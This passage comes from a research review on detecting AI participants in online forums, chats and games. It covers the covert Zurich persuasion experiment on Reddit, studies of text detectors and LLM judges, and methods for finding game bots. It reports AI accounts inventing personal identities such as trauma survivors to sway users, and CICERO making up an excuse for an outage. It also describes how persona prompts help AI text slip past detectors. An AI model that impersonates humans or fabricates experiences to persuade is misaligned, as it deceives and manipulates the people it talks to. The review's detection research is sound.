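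It also does not show that people could learn to do as well. People can't count function words during a discussion, but they might learn to notice when a teammate is unusually cheerful or their casual manner seems forced. A fairer comparison would give people labelled chats to study before testing them on new ones.

### The covert accounts on r/changemyview

The best-known test outside the laboratory took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to study persuasion. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the archive that was later released. It reports that the researchers ran 34 accounts, and that the archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 of them. The Decoder gives a total of 1,783 comments.

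For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the most promising one, and the software posted it after a random delay. The researchers told the forum's moderators that they had checked every comment for harmful content before it appeared. Of the archived comments, 43% included a claim about the writer's identity or personal experience, such as being a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

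The accounts earned deltas, which users of the forum award to comments that have changed their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users in late April, in an announcement preserved in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025).

The experiment does not show whether users noticed the fake accounts. The researchers were studying persuasion, and the available reports include no survey asking users whom they had suspected, so there is no hit rate (how often users suspected the AI accounts) or false alarm rate (how often they suspected human commenters). The absence of a public outcry before the announcement is weak evidence that nobody noticed, because users may have kept their suspicions to themselves for fear of breaking one of the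 forum's rules for comments. The moderators felt they had to assure users that discussing the fake accounts under the announcement would not break that rule. A delta doesn't show that a user suspected nothing, because someone can find an argument convincing and still suspect that a machine wrote it.

Reddit itself noticed more. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and that its chief legal officer said it had been able to detect many of them. The other 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the same officer as saying that Reddit had not known about the experiment in advance. Both statements can be true, since a platform can remove suspicious accounts without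 knowing who is behind them.

Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, a hit rate of 62%, but nobody knows how many genuine users the same checks removed. In their announcement, the moderators said only that the accounts had violated Reddit's terms of service. Reddit may have detected them from how they were registered or operated rather than from what they wrote.

As in the team experiment, the AI text differed measurably from human text. Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI comments with human counter-arguments from the forum and found that the AI comments appealed to authority more often, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on personal experience. But Jaidka and Ahmed knew which comments were AI-generated, so their comparison doesn't show that an ordinary reader could have used these differences to identify an AI comment.

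### People who know that AI may be present but not where

Some experiments fall between warned and unwarned tests. They tell people that AI might be taking part, but give them another task and ask about AI only at the end. *LLMs Among Us*, an early example on the social network Mastodon, mixed people with bots running on several language models. Participants knew that both were present but not in what proportion. A related study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), found that people were poor at telling whether a person or an AI had written a post but could still feel some discomfort when reading AI-generated text. That resembles the slightly lower ratings that AI teammates received for seeming human.

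Two experiments from 2026 asked participants about their group as a whole instead of about particular members. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, invited 221 marketing students at a US university to discuss Thanksgiving in nine online threads. Three threads were entirely human, three included generic AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on real Reddit users. Everyone had read in the consent form that AI agents might take part, and everyone appeared under an invented name. Afterwards, the students said whether they thought anyone in their discussion had been an AI.

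In the threads with AI, 66% of students (generic agents) and 64% (personas) thought that someone was an AI, but so did 61% in the all-human threads. Without the all-human threads, the first two figures could look like moderate success. Counting "yes" answers as hits in the threads with AI and as false alarms in the all-human threads gives a d′ of about 0.1, similar to that of the unwarned teammates.

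Only 7% of the generic agents' comments contained words like "I" or "my", compared with 94% of the comments by agents with personas. In a conversation about family memories, the near absence of such words was a clue that the generic agents were AI. Yet the students suspected AI about equally often in both kinds of thread.

This result is imprecise. About 70 students answered in each condition, so the true difference between threads with and without AI could easily be 15 percentage points. Students also filled in the questionnaire after their first visit, and the agents posted only in response to human activity, so students who arrived early may have seen few or no AI comments. The 61% can't be compared with the 28% false alarm rate in the team experiment, because each thread had about two dozen human participants and a student only had to suspect one of them to answer yes.

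Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used a game without conversation. In each of 40 rounds, 20 players chose between two roads, and each road became slower as more players took it. Every player saw a message that named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round and warned that others might now switch to it. In response to the warning, the AI players, which ran on a GPT model, almost never chose the named road.

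Groups contained 5, 10 or 15 AI players. The human players knew that some of the others were AI but not how many or which ones. At the end, 230 of them estimated the percentage of AI players.

| AI players in the group | Average estimate | How often people chose the named road |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 65% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 75% | 69% | 91% |

People's estimates of the AI share rose by only six percentage points when the real share rose by 50. The average estimate was close to correct in groups with 75% AI, but only because people gave roughly the same answer whatever the real share was. Researchers who had tested only those groups might have concluded that people are good at estimating how many AI players they face. Anyone who asks for such estimates should therefore vary the real share.

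People did adapt their choices to the number of AI players, although they did not recognise how many there were. They chose the named road about half the time in all-human groups, and more often as the number of AI players increased. With 15 AI players, people's travel time averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the AI players. Ezaki and colleagues point out that people could have learned which road was usually faster without understanding why. The game also gave them little evidence of how many players were AI, since they saw the effects of the others' choices but nothing that anyone wrote.

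Both experiments suggest that a general notice that AI may be present does little to help people tell whether it is there or how common it is. Neither compared people who received the notice with people who didn't, so they can't show whether it made people more suspicious.

### Consent and what it costs

The main objection to the Reddit experiment is that nobody had agreed to take part. Alpert and Adams call informed consent the most basic ethical requirement and compare the case with Facebook's 2014 study of emotional contagion, which manipulated the feeds of more than 689,000 people. On Reddit, the researchers also had a language model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history to tailor replies to them. 404 Media reports that in the prompt for this step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

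The moderators also objected on behalf of the forum, which bans undisclosed AI. They argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals, and that publishing the results would encourage more. If users can no longer assume that a personal story comes from a person, people who tell true stories may also be harmed.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to tell participants as much as possible and to fully follow the platform's rules. The moderators say that the researchers later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the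 university stood by its approval but that the principal investigator had received a warning. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers decided not to publish.

The importance of a research question is a weak defence for studying it covertly when there are other ways to study it. OpenAI had recruited testers to evaluate posts from the same forum in order to study persuasion. The case for covert fieldwork is even weaker for detection, because researchers have to ask participants which accounts they suspected, and asking reveals that an AI may be present. On an open forum, researchers also can't be sure that the other accounts belong to people. Alpert and Adams suggest that some of those who replied to the Zurich accounts may have been bots.

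As a compromise, Yan and colleagues recruited people who agreed to join a study, but told them only in the debriefing that some teammates had been AI. A university ethics committee approved the plan, and no participant complained. This is still deception, although it lasted only ten minutes, and participants with a contrarian AI teammate felt less safe in their group. Chakraborty and colleagues avoided most of the deception by mentioning AI in the consent form, but this meant that their participants had been warned.

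Even the middle course differs from real platforms in important ways. Paid participants know that researchers are watching them, and they meet strangers who have made-up names and no profile or posting history to look up. A Reddit user who has doubts about an account can read everything it has posted, and may have months to do so. But someone scrolling through a forum may pay far less attention than a participant who has to agree on a ranking with two teammates. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often people detect AI on a real platform.

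Debriefing also reduces the number of suitable participants for later studies. Someone who has learned that a teammate was an AI will probably suspect one in the next study, whatever its instructions say. Researchers who recruit from the same pool therefore can't assume that people are unsuspecting just because nobody has warned them. They can ask at the end whether participants have been in such a study before, and report the results for newcomers separately.

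## Testing software that reads conversations

The classifier that identified AI teammates so reliably was trained on labelled chats with the same agents. Software on a live platform rarely has that advantage, and will encounter models, prompts and people that its developers never saw. The judges in this section use only the text, but they differ in how they use it and in which kinds of AI participant they fail on.

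### How the three kinds of judge work

Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. After "I'd love a cup of", it gives "tea" a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. Text generated by a model consists mostly of tokens to which the model gives a high probability, so it tends to be more predictable to that model than a person's text is. The simplest detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in a passage and flags the passage if the average is above a threshold.

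Some people also write predictably, however. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, therefore compare each passage with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. The detector blanks out random pairs of words until 15% of the passage is gone, and a second model fills the gaps. Repeating this gives about 100 variants.
2. A language model scores the original and the variants.
3. The detector subtracts the variants' average score from the original's:

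gap = log p(original) − average of log p(variants)

DetectGPT compares the probability a model assigns to a passage with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. A large drop suggests that the model wrote the passage, because a model tends to produce wording it rates as probable, and most small changes make that wording less probable. Changes to a person's wording may raise or lower the probability. On news articles written by one large model of the time, DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. But it used probabilities from the same model that wrote the articles, and the method is meant for passages of about a paragraph. Someone checking a chat usually doesn't know which model to suspect and may have only a few words per message. A successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), is faster because it uses the probabilities of individual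 tokens instead of scoring the passage repeatedly.

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts labelled human or AI and adjusts a neural network until its output matches the labels. The developer doesn't specify which features the network should use, so it can pick up patterns that no one has thought of, including useless ones. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of scientific papers, in which a human text was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while an AI text was formatted normally. A classifier trained on such material could score very well by detecting the stray spaces.

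GPTZero belongs to this second kind, although Hager and colleagues describe it as statistical. That label fits an early version, which measured how predictable a text was and how much this varied between sentences, according to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023). Adam and colleagues, most of whom work for GPTZero, describe the current product as a network trained on labelled texts to classify documents as human, AI or mixed. Its training material includes 16 million news documents but only 32,000 conversations, all labelled AI.

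The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model that gets the conversation and a question. It needs no labelled examples and relies on what it has already learned about how people and AI systems write. This did not work well at first. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below chance overall when judging chat transcripts.

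### Inverse Turing Bench

Hager and colleagues built Inverse Turing Bench to compare judges that read conversations by giving them all the same ones. It consists of 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, leaving out the shortest dialogues. In one dialogue of each pair, the questioner was talking to a person, and in the other to an AI. The judge has to pick the one with the person.

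The researchers gave the language models both transcripts and told them to ignore the questioner. They also warned the models that the AI was highly advanced and the differences might be subtle, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". GPTZero scored each dialogue separately, and the researchers took the one with the higher probability of being human as its choice. The table shows selected results, with the best setting for each judge.

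| Judge | Kind | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Trained classifier | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Language model | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Language model | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Language model | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 63.2% |
| People | Questioners in the original chats | 54.6% |
| GPT-4 | Language model | 48.3% |
| DetectGPT | Statistical detector | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 39.9% |

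With 557 pairs, a judge who guessed would usually score between 46% and 54%. The results for GPT-4 and DetectGPT are therefore indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-3.5 was wrong more often than guessing would explain, as people were when judging GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt.

Newer and larger language models generally did better. Extra reasoning made little difference to Opus 4.6, which scored 77.6% without any, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse at its highest reasoning setting than with none. The best judges were released after the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues point out that their training data may have included text from those models. It is unknown whether they would do as well against AI participants of their own generation.

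Anyone can submit answers to the benchmark's live leaderboard, so these first scores are only a starting point. When Hager and colleagues trained a small classifier on part of the benchmark, it judged 78% of the remaining pairs correctly, about as many as Opus 4.6. A high score from a later entry therefore means much less if the judge was trained on these dialogues.

DetectGPT's result is weak evidence about statistical detectors in general. Hager and colleagues had to score other models' text with a small model from 2022, and many of the AI's replies were under five words. *Utterance-level Detection Framework for LLM-Involved Content Detection in Conversational Setting* (Zhou and Rui, 2026) also reports low accuracy for DetectGPT on conversations, from 54% to 66% depending on which model had taken part. But on the same conversations, Fast-DetectGPT reached 76% for GPT-4o and at least 95%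 for four other models.

### Persona prompts and ELIZA

The overall scores don't show how much accuracy varied with the AI's prompt. Opus 4.6 picked the person in 95.8% of pairs when the AI had no persona prompt, but in 59.0% when it had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 57.6%, and people's fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same.

The persona prompt instructed the model to send very short replies, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and not pretend to know much. These instructions remove the traits readers associate with chatbots. The language models judging the conversations seem to rely on enough of the same cues as people to be fooled in a similar way, though less badly, since they still did somewhat better than chance.

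GPTZero picked the person in 36 of the 61 pairs (59.0%) that included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which is compatible with guessing. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. Anyone who follows the conversation can recognize ELIZA immediately, because it mostly turns the other person's words back into questions. But a human programmer wrote its stock phrases, which presumably look nothing like the AI text GPTZero was trained on. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is "more of an LLM detector than an AI detector".

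The paper explains the contrast as one between statistical detection, which relies on patterns in the wording, and semantic detection, which relies on the meaning of the conversation. Since GPTZero is a trained classifier and the only purely statistical detector in the test did no better than chance, the evidence favours training on labelled AI text over measuring how predictable the text is.

ELIZA is obsolete, but a detector of machine-written text would also be no help in finding current bots that post canned replies or copied headlines. Hager and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The simplest way would be to flag a participant if either judge does. This should catch more AI participants, but it would also flag every human whom either judge mistakes for an AI.

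The mix of AI participants in a test can therefore determine which judge scores highest. Nearly half of the pairs in the benchmark involve a persona prompt. If only one pair in ten did, Opus 4.6 would score about 92% and probably overtake GPTZero. A tester should report results separately for each type of AI participant, and calculate an overall score only for a mix that resembles the population of interest.

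### From pairs to single conversations

Most users of a detector have one conversation to judge and no known human to compare it with. In that situation, GPTZero's accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. When GPTZero compares a pair, it can give a person's casual chat a 60% probability of being AI and still identify the person correctly, as long as it gives the AI's chat a higher probability. If it judges the casual chat alone, the same score wrongly labels the person as AI.

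If scores follow the assumed bell curves, the change of format accounts for about eight of the twelve points lost. The rest probably comes from a cutoff that doesn't suit chats. GPTZero adjusts its scores to avoid false alarms, which would make it miss AI participants. But if the only conversations in a classifier's training data were AI ones, it might treat the chat format itself as a sign of AI and flag humans. Hager and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms separately, so it isn't clear which happened here.

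Anyone planning to use a detector on chats can reduce this part of the problem by collecting labelled chats from the same setting, using some to choose a cutoff and the rest to test it. A vendor's results on documents can't replace this test. GPTZero, for example, was between 98.7% and 99.9% accurate in the company's own tests, but those tests used essays, reviews, abstracts and creative writing.

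### People and GPT models judging the same answers

The benchmark's human judges took part in live chats, while the software read transcripts. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison by giving people and language models the same material. They used written answers to questions about short stories involving, for example, irony or deception. Each judge saw a story and two correct answers to the same question, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half of the judges had to find the AI's answer and half the person's. The 3,824 people who took part made one judgement each.

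| Judge | AI that wrote the answers | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

These values are best compared only with each other. Zhao and colleagues don't divide by √2 to allow for the side-by-side format, so their d′ is larger than it would be with that correction. For people judging GPT-5's answers, 0.77 corresponds to about 65% correct and 0.27 to about 55%. The highest possible d′ is about 2.6, because each pair of answers had only four judgements in each order, so GPT-5 scored close to the maximum.

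GPT-4's results depended on the wording of the question. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the person. Because its own answers were usually longer than people's, this tendency led it to the right choice when it had to find the AI and the wrong one when it had to find the person. It also favoured whichever answer came first. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should therefore ask the question both ways and swap the order of the texts.

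Zhao and colleagues also measured 12 features of the answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. A simple statistical model using only these features could tell people's answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. Length no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's, but punctuation and typing errors had become more informative. Judges still treated length as a clue, but when looking for the AI, those who often used chatbots relied on punctuation and typing errors instead and were more accurate. This is one of the few signs that experience with AI helps judges, although it did not help them when they were looking for the person.

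GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its verdicts. It named many of the features that predicted its choices, but sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described detail and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but was more likely to judge a participant human when they were present. People's explanations matched their choices better. Moderators should not treat a language model's reasons for flagging someone as an account of how it reached the verdict, or as further evidence for it.

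GPT-5 may have done well partly because it was judging its own answers. Zhao and colleagues changed the judge and the writer together, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 would do as well at judging another company's model. The models also hadn't been told to pass as human. The closest comparison in Inverse Turing Bench is Opus 4.6's score of 95.8% against AI without a persona, and a persona prompt might well have lowered GPT-5's score too.

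### What to check before relying on a detector

A detector's advertised accuracy is usually measured on texts similar to those it was trained on. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that such figures are too optimistic and can be similar for detectors that perform very differently on unfamiliar material. They report that GPTZero generalises poorly to older and weaker models such as GPT-2, which is consistent with its trouble with ELIZA. A test should therefore include AI participants that the detector's developers are unlikely to have used, with varied prompts and designs as well as different underlying models. Zhou and Rui trained a classifier on dialogues by three models and found it about 96% accurate on two others, but all five models had followed the same procedure for imitating the same human dialogues. On long written answers, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%, depending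 on the subject.

Testers should also record the detector's version. GPTZero's *AI Detection* criticizes academic papers for treating detectors as if they never changed, which often makes comparisons meaningless. The company benefits when old results are set aside, but the point is fair, and it also means a good result may not hold after the next update.

Short messages are difficult for every kind of software detector because they contain little evidence. Zhou and Rui's classifier was 88% accurate after one exchange, 94% after two and 98% after four. Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy on GPT-4o fell from 76% for whole conversations to 52% for single messages. Longer dialogues were not consistently easier to classify in Inverse Turing Bench, but the benchmark didn't include the shortest ones. Testers should give a detector the same number of messages it will have when someone must act on its verdict.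 They should also decide in advance how to count cases in which it returns no verdict, as GPTZero does for some very short sentences.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages. Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero on 1,100 human texts and 1,100 AI texts in 24 languages. It caught 97.6% of the AI texts and flagged almost none of the human ones. But these rates are averages across languages, with only about 46 human texts in each. Even if a detector flags none of 46 texts, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 6%. The texts were also not chats, and colloquial writing can differ a lot from the standard language, as the Finnish test showed.

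People writing in a second language need a separate check, because a detector can have a low false alarm rate overall and a high one for them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found several detectors biased against non-native speakers. A likely reason is that people with a smaller vocabulary rely on common words and phrases, which makes their writing more predictable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that methods like DetectGPT have an advantage here because they need no training texts, but a method that measures predictability could easily have the same bias. Checking for it requires enough second-language writers to estimate their false alarm rate separately. If a detector raised no false alarms on about 300 of them, the rate would probably be below 1%.

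Texts that a person wrote with help from AI are the hardest to score. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) asked 99 people to write essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every change and every request to a language model. The researchers kept 362 texts, 95 of them written without AI. Across all 362, a model wrote about half of the average text.

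Dycke and colleagues ran ten detectors under several definitions of "AI text". When a text counted as AI if a model had produced at least half of it, the two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, wrongly flagged 11.5% and 15.5% of the remaining texts. Most of the eight freely available detectors flagged nearly everything. Some of the commercial detectors' errors are debatable, because the study counted a verdict of "mixed" as "AI", so a detector that correctly called a one-third-AI text "mixed" was marked wrong.

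Many universities and workplaces might adopt a rule that lets people use AI to polish their language but not to write for them. The results were much worse under this rule. GPTZero flagged 54% of the allowed sentences, and Pangram flagged 60%. The detectors had only the finished text, which doesn't show what the writer asked the model to do.

GPTZero has a category for polished text, and in the company's own test it correctly identified 90% of 4,631 such texts. But it treats polished text as a type of AI text, so someone who wrote a message and had a chatbot correct the grammar can be labeled "AI". That label is wrong if the question is whether a person is taking part. People writing in a second language probably use such help more than others, so they risk a false alarm whether or not they have their wording corrected. Testers should include polished messages from known humans and report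 how often the detector flags them, separately from its false alarm rate for unaided writing.

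## Finding bots in online games

Game companies were looking for programs among their players long before language models could hold a conversation. Most of these programs are game bots, which play in place of a person. They are a particular problem in multiplayer role-playing games, where thousands of characters share a world and fight monsters for items and virtual gold. Some players pay real money for the gold, so a person who runs many bots around the clock can earn an income. The bots use up monsters and items that other players want, and the extra gold causes inflation.

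A game gives the judge far more evidence than a chat does, because the operator's servers can record every action for weeks. But acting on that evidence means acting against a paying customer. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs*, describe the practice of the Korean publisher NC, formerly NCSOFT. They write that false alarms carry legal and operational risks, and that staff must be able to show players who complain why the system flagged them.

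### From action logs to a ban

Operators can also look for bots outside their own logs. They can scan players' computers for known bot programs, but bot makers evade such scans easily, according to Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*. Monitoring network traffic can make the game lag. Most operators therefore prefer to work from server logs, and the procedure usually goes like this:

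1. The server records what each character does and when. Detailed logging can overload it, so some systems store only totals for every few minutes.
2. Analysts turn the logs into features, such as hours played, items collected, routes taken and trading partners.
3. If the operator has labelled accounts, it trains a classifier on them. Otherwise, clustering software looks for groups of characters that behave almost identically, as bots under one owner tend to.
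4. Staff review the flagged characters along with other evidence, such as payments.
5. The operator bans the accounts it considers proven and deals with the complaints.

Kang and colleagues found large differences between bots and people in 88 days of logs from 2010 for Aion, an NCSOFT game. A person can hardly harvest more than 1,000 items in a day, but 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000. Bots' parties (groups that fight together) also lasted much longer, averaging over four hours for 80% of bots and under two hours and 20 minutes for 80% of people. People teamed up with about 18 times as many different characters as bots did, because bots mostly teamed up with a few other bots. Five characters did little but collect, and received items by in-game mail more than 6,000 times.

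Movement is a less reliable sign of a bot. Simple bots follow fixed routes, but their makers can easily make the routes less regular, as Chung, Park and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*.

### Three studies with 96% accuracy

Three studies of role-playing games report an accuracy of about 96%, but the figure means something different in each.

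Chung and colleagues suspected that a single model for all players would confuse play styles with bot behaviour, since someone who loves fighting may resemble a bot that hunts all day. They therefore grouped players by behaviour and trained a separate classifier for each group. On a month of data from the Korean game Yul-Hyul-Gang-Ho Online, the separate models were 96.20% accurate, compared with 94.27% for a single model. With 12 simple features, the gain was larger, from 84.7% to 91.5%, so separate models seem to help most when the features are crude.

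This game sold players a legal bot as an item, so the researchers didn't have to rely on bans to know who was using one. But players had no reason to hide a legal bot, which probably made detection easier. The researchers used equal numbers of bots and people, so precision would be lower in a game where bots are a smaller share of players.

Kang and colleagues tested their classifier against NCSOFT's list of banned accounts and measured an accuracy of 96.06%. Only 15% of the characters were on the list, so labelling every character human would have been about 85% accurate. The classifier's hit rate was 74%, and 95.6% of the characters it flagged were on the list. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.6% and a d′ of about 3.1. This cautious threshold suits a company worried about wrongful bans, but it missed about a quarter of the bots that the company had already caught by other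 means.

Park, Park and Kim (2020), in *Understand Watchdogs*, used Aion data from the same period. Their first two classifiers were 88.5% and 90.1% accurate, and often mistook people who play a lot for bots. Adding "heavy user" as a third category raised accuracy to 96.02% and cut false alarms from 881 to 327. However, they had defined heavy users by the features that misled the earlier classifier. The new classifier could largely recover the category from those features, so the gain may overstate how well it would separate heavy players from bots elsewhere.

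Park and colleagues also removed the two features that had mattered most to one classifier, daily playing time and daily items obtained, and its accuracy didn't fall. Many signs of a bot carry overlapping information, so hiding one or two may not help the bot much.

### Why a ban list is weak ground truth

A ban list contains only the bots that the operator has already caught, so any bot the staff missed counts as human. The test records detecting such a bot as a false alarm and missing it as a correct answer. A classifier trained on the list also learns to detect the kinds of bot that the operator was already good at finding. The 96.06% therefore measures agreement with NCSOFT's past enforcement. Much research on social media has the same weakness.

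Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the ban list is incomplete. NCSOFT banned accounts only after they collected enough penalty points, and some bots stayed below the threshold. The characters that the classifier seemed to have flagged wrongly behaved much like banned bots, and the researchers suggest that they were bots the company had not yet blocked. That is plausible for some, but a human who plays heavily could behave much the same way. If every false alarm may be an undiscovered bot, researchers can no longer use the ban list to show that the classifier has mistaken a human for a bot.

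The list can also include people. According to Park and colleagues, NCSOFT staff read suspicious players' logs by hand, then corrected labels when customer inquiries or other evidence showed that someone was not a bot. People who quit after a wrongful ban would never have had their labels corrected. Park and colleagues' version of the Aion data contains 6,213 bots, whereas Kang and colleagues count 7,702 over almost exactly the same dates. Neither paper explains the difference, though corrected labels or different ways of preparing the data could account for some of it.

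To estimate how many bots it misses, an operator would have to review a random sample of unflagged accounts. It could also run its own bots and see how many its system catches, although those bots might differ from the ones farmers use.

### How NC finds bots now

These studies are now mainly of historical interest. NC's recent systems look for characters that behave alike and need no ban list for training.

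*Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) describes software for finding bots that raise characters' levels automatically. The software records how many minutes a character takes to reach each level, up to level 50, and searches for clusters of three or more characters with very similar records. GPT-4o then reads the records and removes characters that don't seem to belong in their cluster. A game master, the employee who decides on sanctions, can then check a plot of the characters' progress.

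In two weeks of data from three mobile games, GPT-4o reduced the average number of suspects per day from 92 to 50, from 72 to 47 and from 130 to 84. The characters left in each cluster had more closely linked login details, which suggests that the model mostly removed people who had been grouped by accident. Son and Kim don't compare the results with known bots, so the hit rate and false alarm rate are unknown, and some of the characters that GPT-4o removed may have been bots.

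The system that Kim and colleagues describe has been in use since late 2024. It records each character's location once a minute and finds groups of at least four that move together throughout the day. NC chose a minimum of four after consulting bot experts and a legal adviser, because one person can hardly control that many characters for long. The system flags possible bots but never bans anyone itself. Staff observe the flagged characters over many sessions, because friends may also travel together for a while.

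The reviewers see a chart in which each character has a row, coloured by its location over the day. If the rows plainly don't match, a reviewer can dismiss the case in seconds. Other cases are harder to judge, especially in a game whose built-in automatic hunting mode keeps characters near one spot for hours. For these, reviewers also examine login times and trades. Members of a bot group often pass their gold to a collector by buying its items at inflated prices. In one game, at least two members had paid the account that received the most in about 80% of groups with such purchases, compared with 1–2% for random groups.

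In a test on logs from February 2024, 91% of the character groups found in one game and 85% in another met NC's criteria for confirming bots. A looser threshold roughly tripled the number of characters in the groups but lowered these figures to 84% and 80%. NC nearly always uses the stricter threshold, because catching the additional bots doesn't justify the effort its reviewers would spend on extra false alarms.

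The criteria are secret, to avoid helping bot makers, and they include an account's past penalties, so the precision figures still depend partly on earlier enforcement. Those figures also don't measure how many bots were missed, and a system that looks for groups of four would miss a bot working alone. Agents that look at the screen and choose their own actions might also escape detection if each took a different route. Neither NC paper reports a test against such agents.

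### BotPrize and CICERO

Players have much less evidence than the game's operator because they see only what happens around them. The BotPrize contest tested whether players could recognise bots in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the contest's design. In the 2012 contest, people and bots fought each other, and each player had an extra "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot.

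*Artificially intelligent game bots pass the Turing test on Turing's centenary* (University of Texas at Austin, 2012) reports that the two bots that shared the prize that year each had a humanness rating of 52%, while people averaged 40%. If the ratings are shares of "human" tags, d′ was about −0.3, so the judges' errors were systematic, as they were with GPT-4.5 in the Turing test. But this compares the two best bots with the average person, and the judges had to decide while being shot at in the game.

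*MirrorBot* attributes one winning bot's success to mirroring the behaviour of other players. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) reports that other bots were recognisable because they aimed too precisely or picked up items without looking at them. Some got stuck on the scenery or kept repeating the same mistake.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and often break them, so a program has to talk as well as play. Meta entered its program CICERO in an online league in 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people, sent about 130 messages per game, and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. These figures don't show whether its opponents suspected it was a program. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO explained its absence with a story about a girlfriend, which *AI Deception* (2023)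 suggests may have made it seem more human.

Forbes reported that CICERO could pass as a human player. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes later games in which players had to mark anyone they thought was an AI, and they could reliably identify CICERO. Its messages were more transactional and did less to build alliances than those of top human players. Both accounts could be right, since the players in the later games were told to look for an AI.

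### Newer tests with players

The more recent tests differ in what players are told about how many AI participants to expect, so scores are hard to compare across tests without knowing what a player would score by guessing.

In the party game Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate everyone else, and the players discuss whom to vote out. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, added one AI to each of 21 text-based games and told the human players about it. When asked afterwards which player was the AI, people were right 59.6% of the time. That is well above the 15% or so expected from guessing, since games had about eight players on average, though Eckhaus and colleagues take the result as a sign that people struggled. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, it implies a d′ of about 1.5, enough to pick the AI from a pair of one AI and one human about 86% of the time.

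The AI ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its messages averaged 11 words, compared with four for people's messages. It timed its messages much as people did, because the researchers had designed it to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues tested children at a summer camp with a game called DoppelBot. Three students chatted under code names with three AI programs, each impersonating one of them. After every round, the students voted on whom to remove. On the first day, 79.3% of the votes went to an AI. On the second, the programs had more personal information and wrote more like the students, but the share rose to 86.7%. A random vote in the first round would be right 60% of the time, because three of the other five players were AI. Students could also easily recognise the program that claimed to be them.

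The improvement was only borderline statistically significant, but the students' tactics changed. The share of messages that drew on something the AI couldn't know rose from 3% to 15%. One student asked "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Unlike the judges in the Turing tests, these students learned after each game who had been an AI. This feedback may have helped them, although a question about the wall works only when the people are in the same room.

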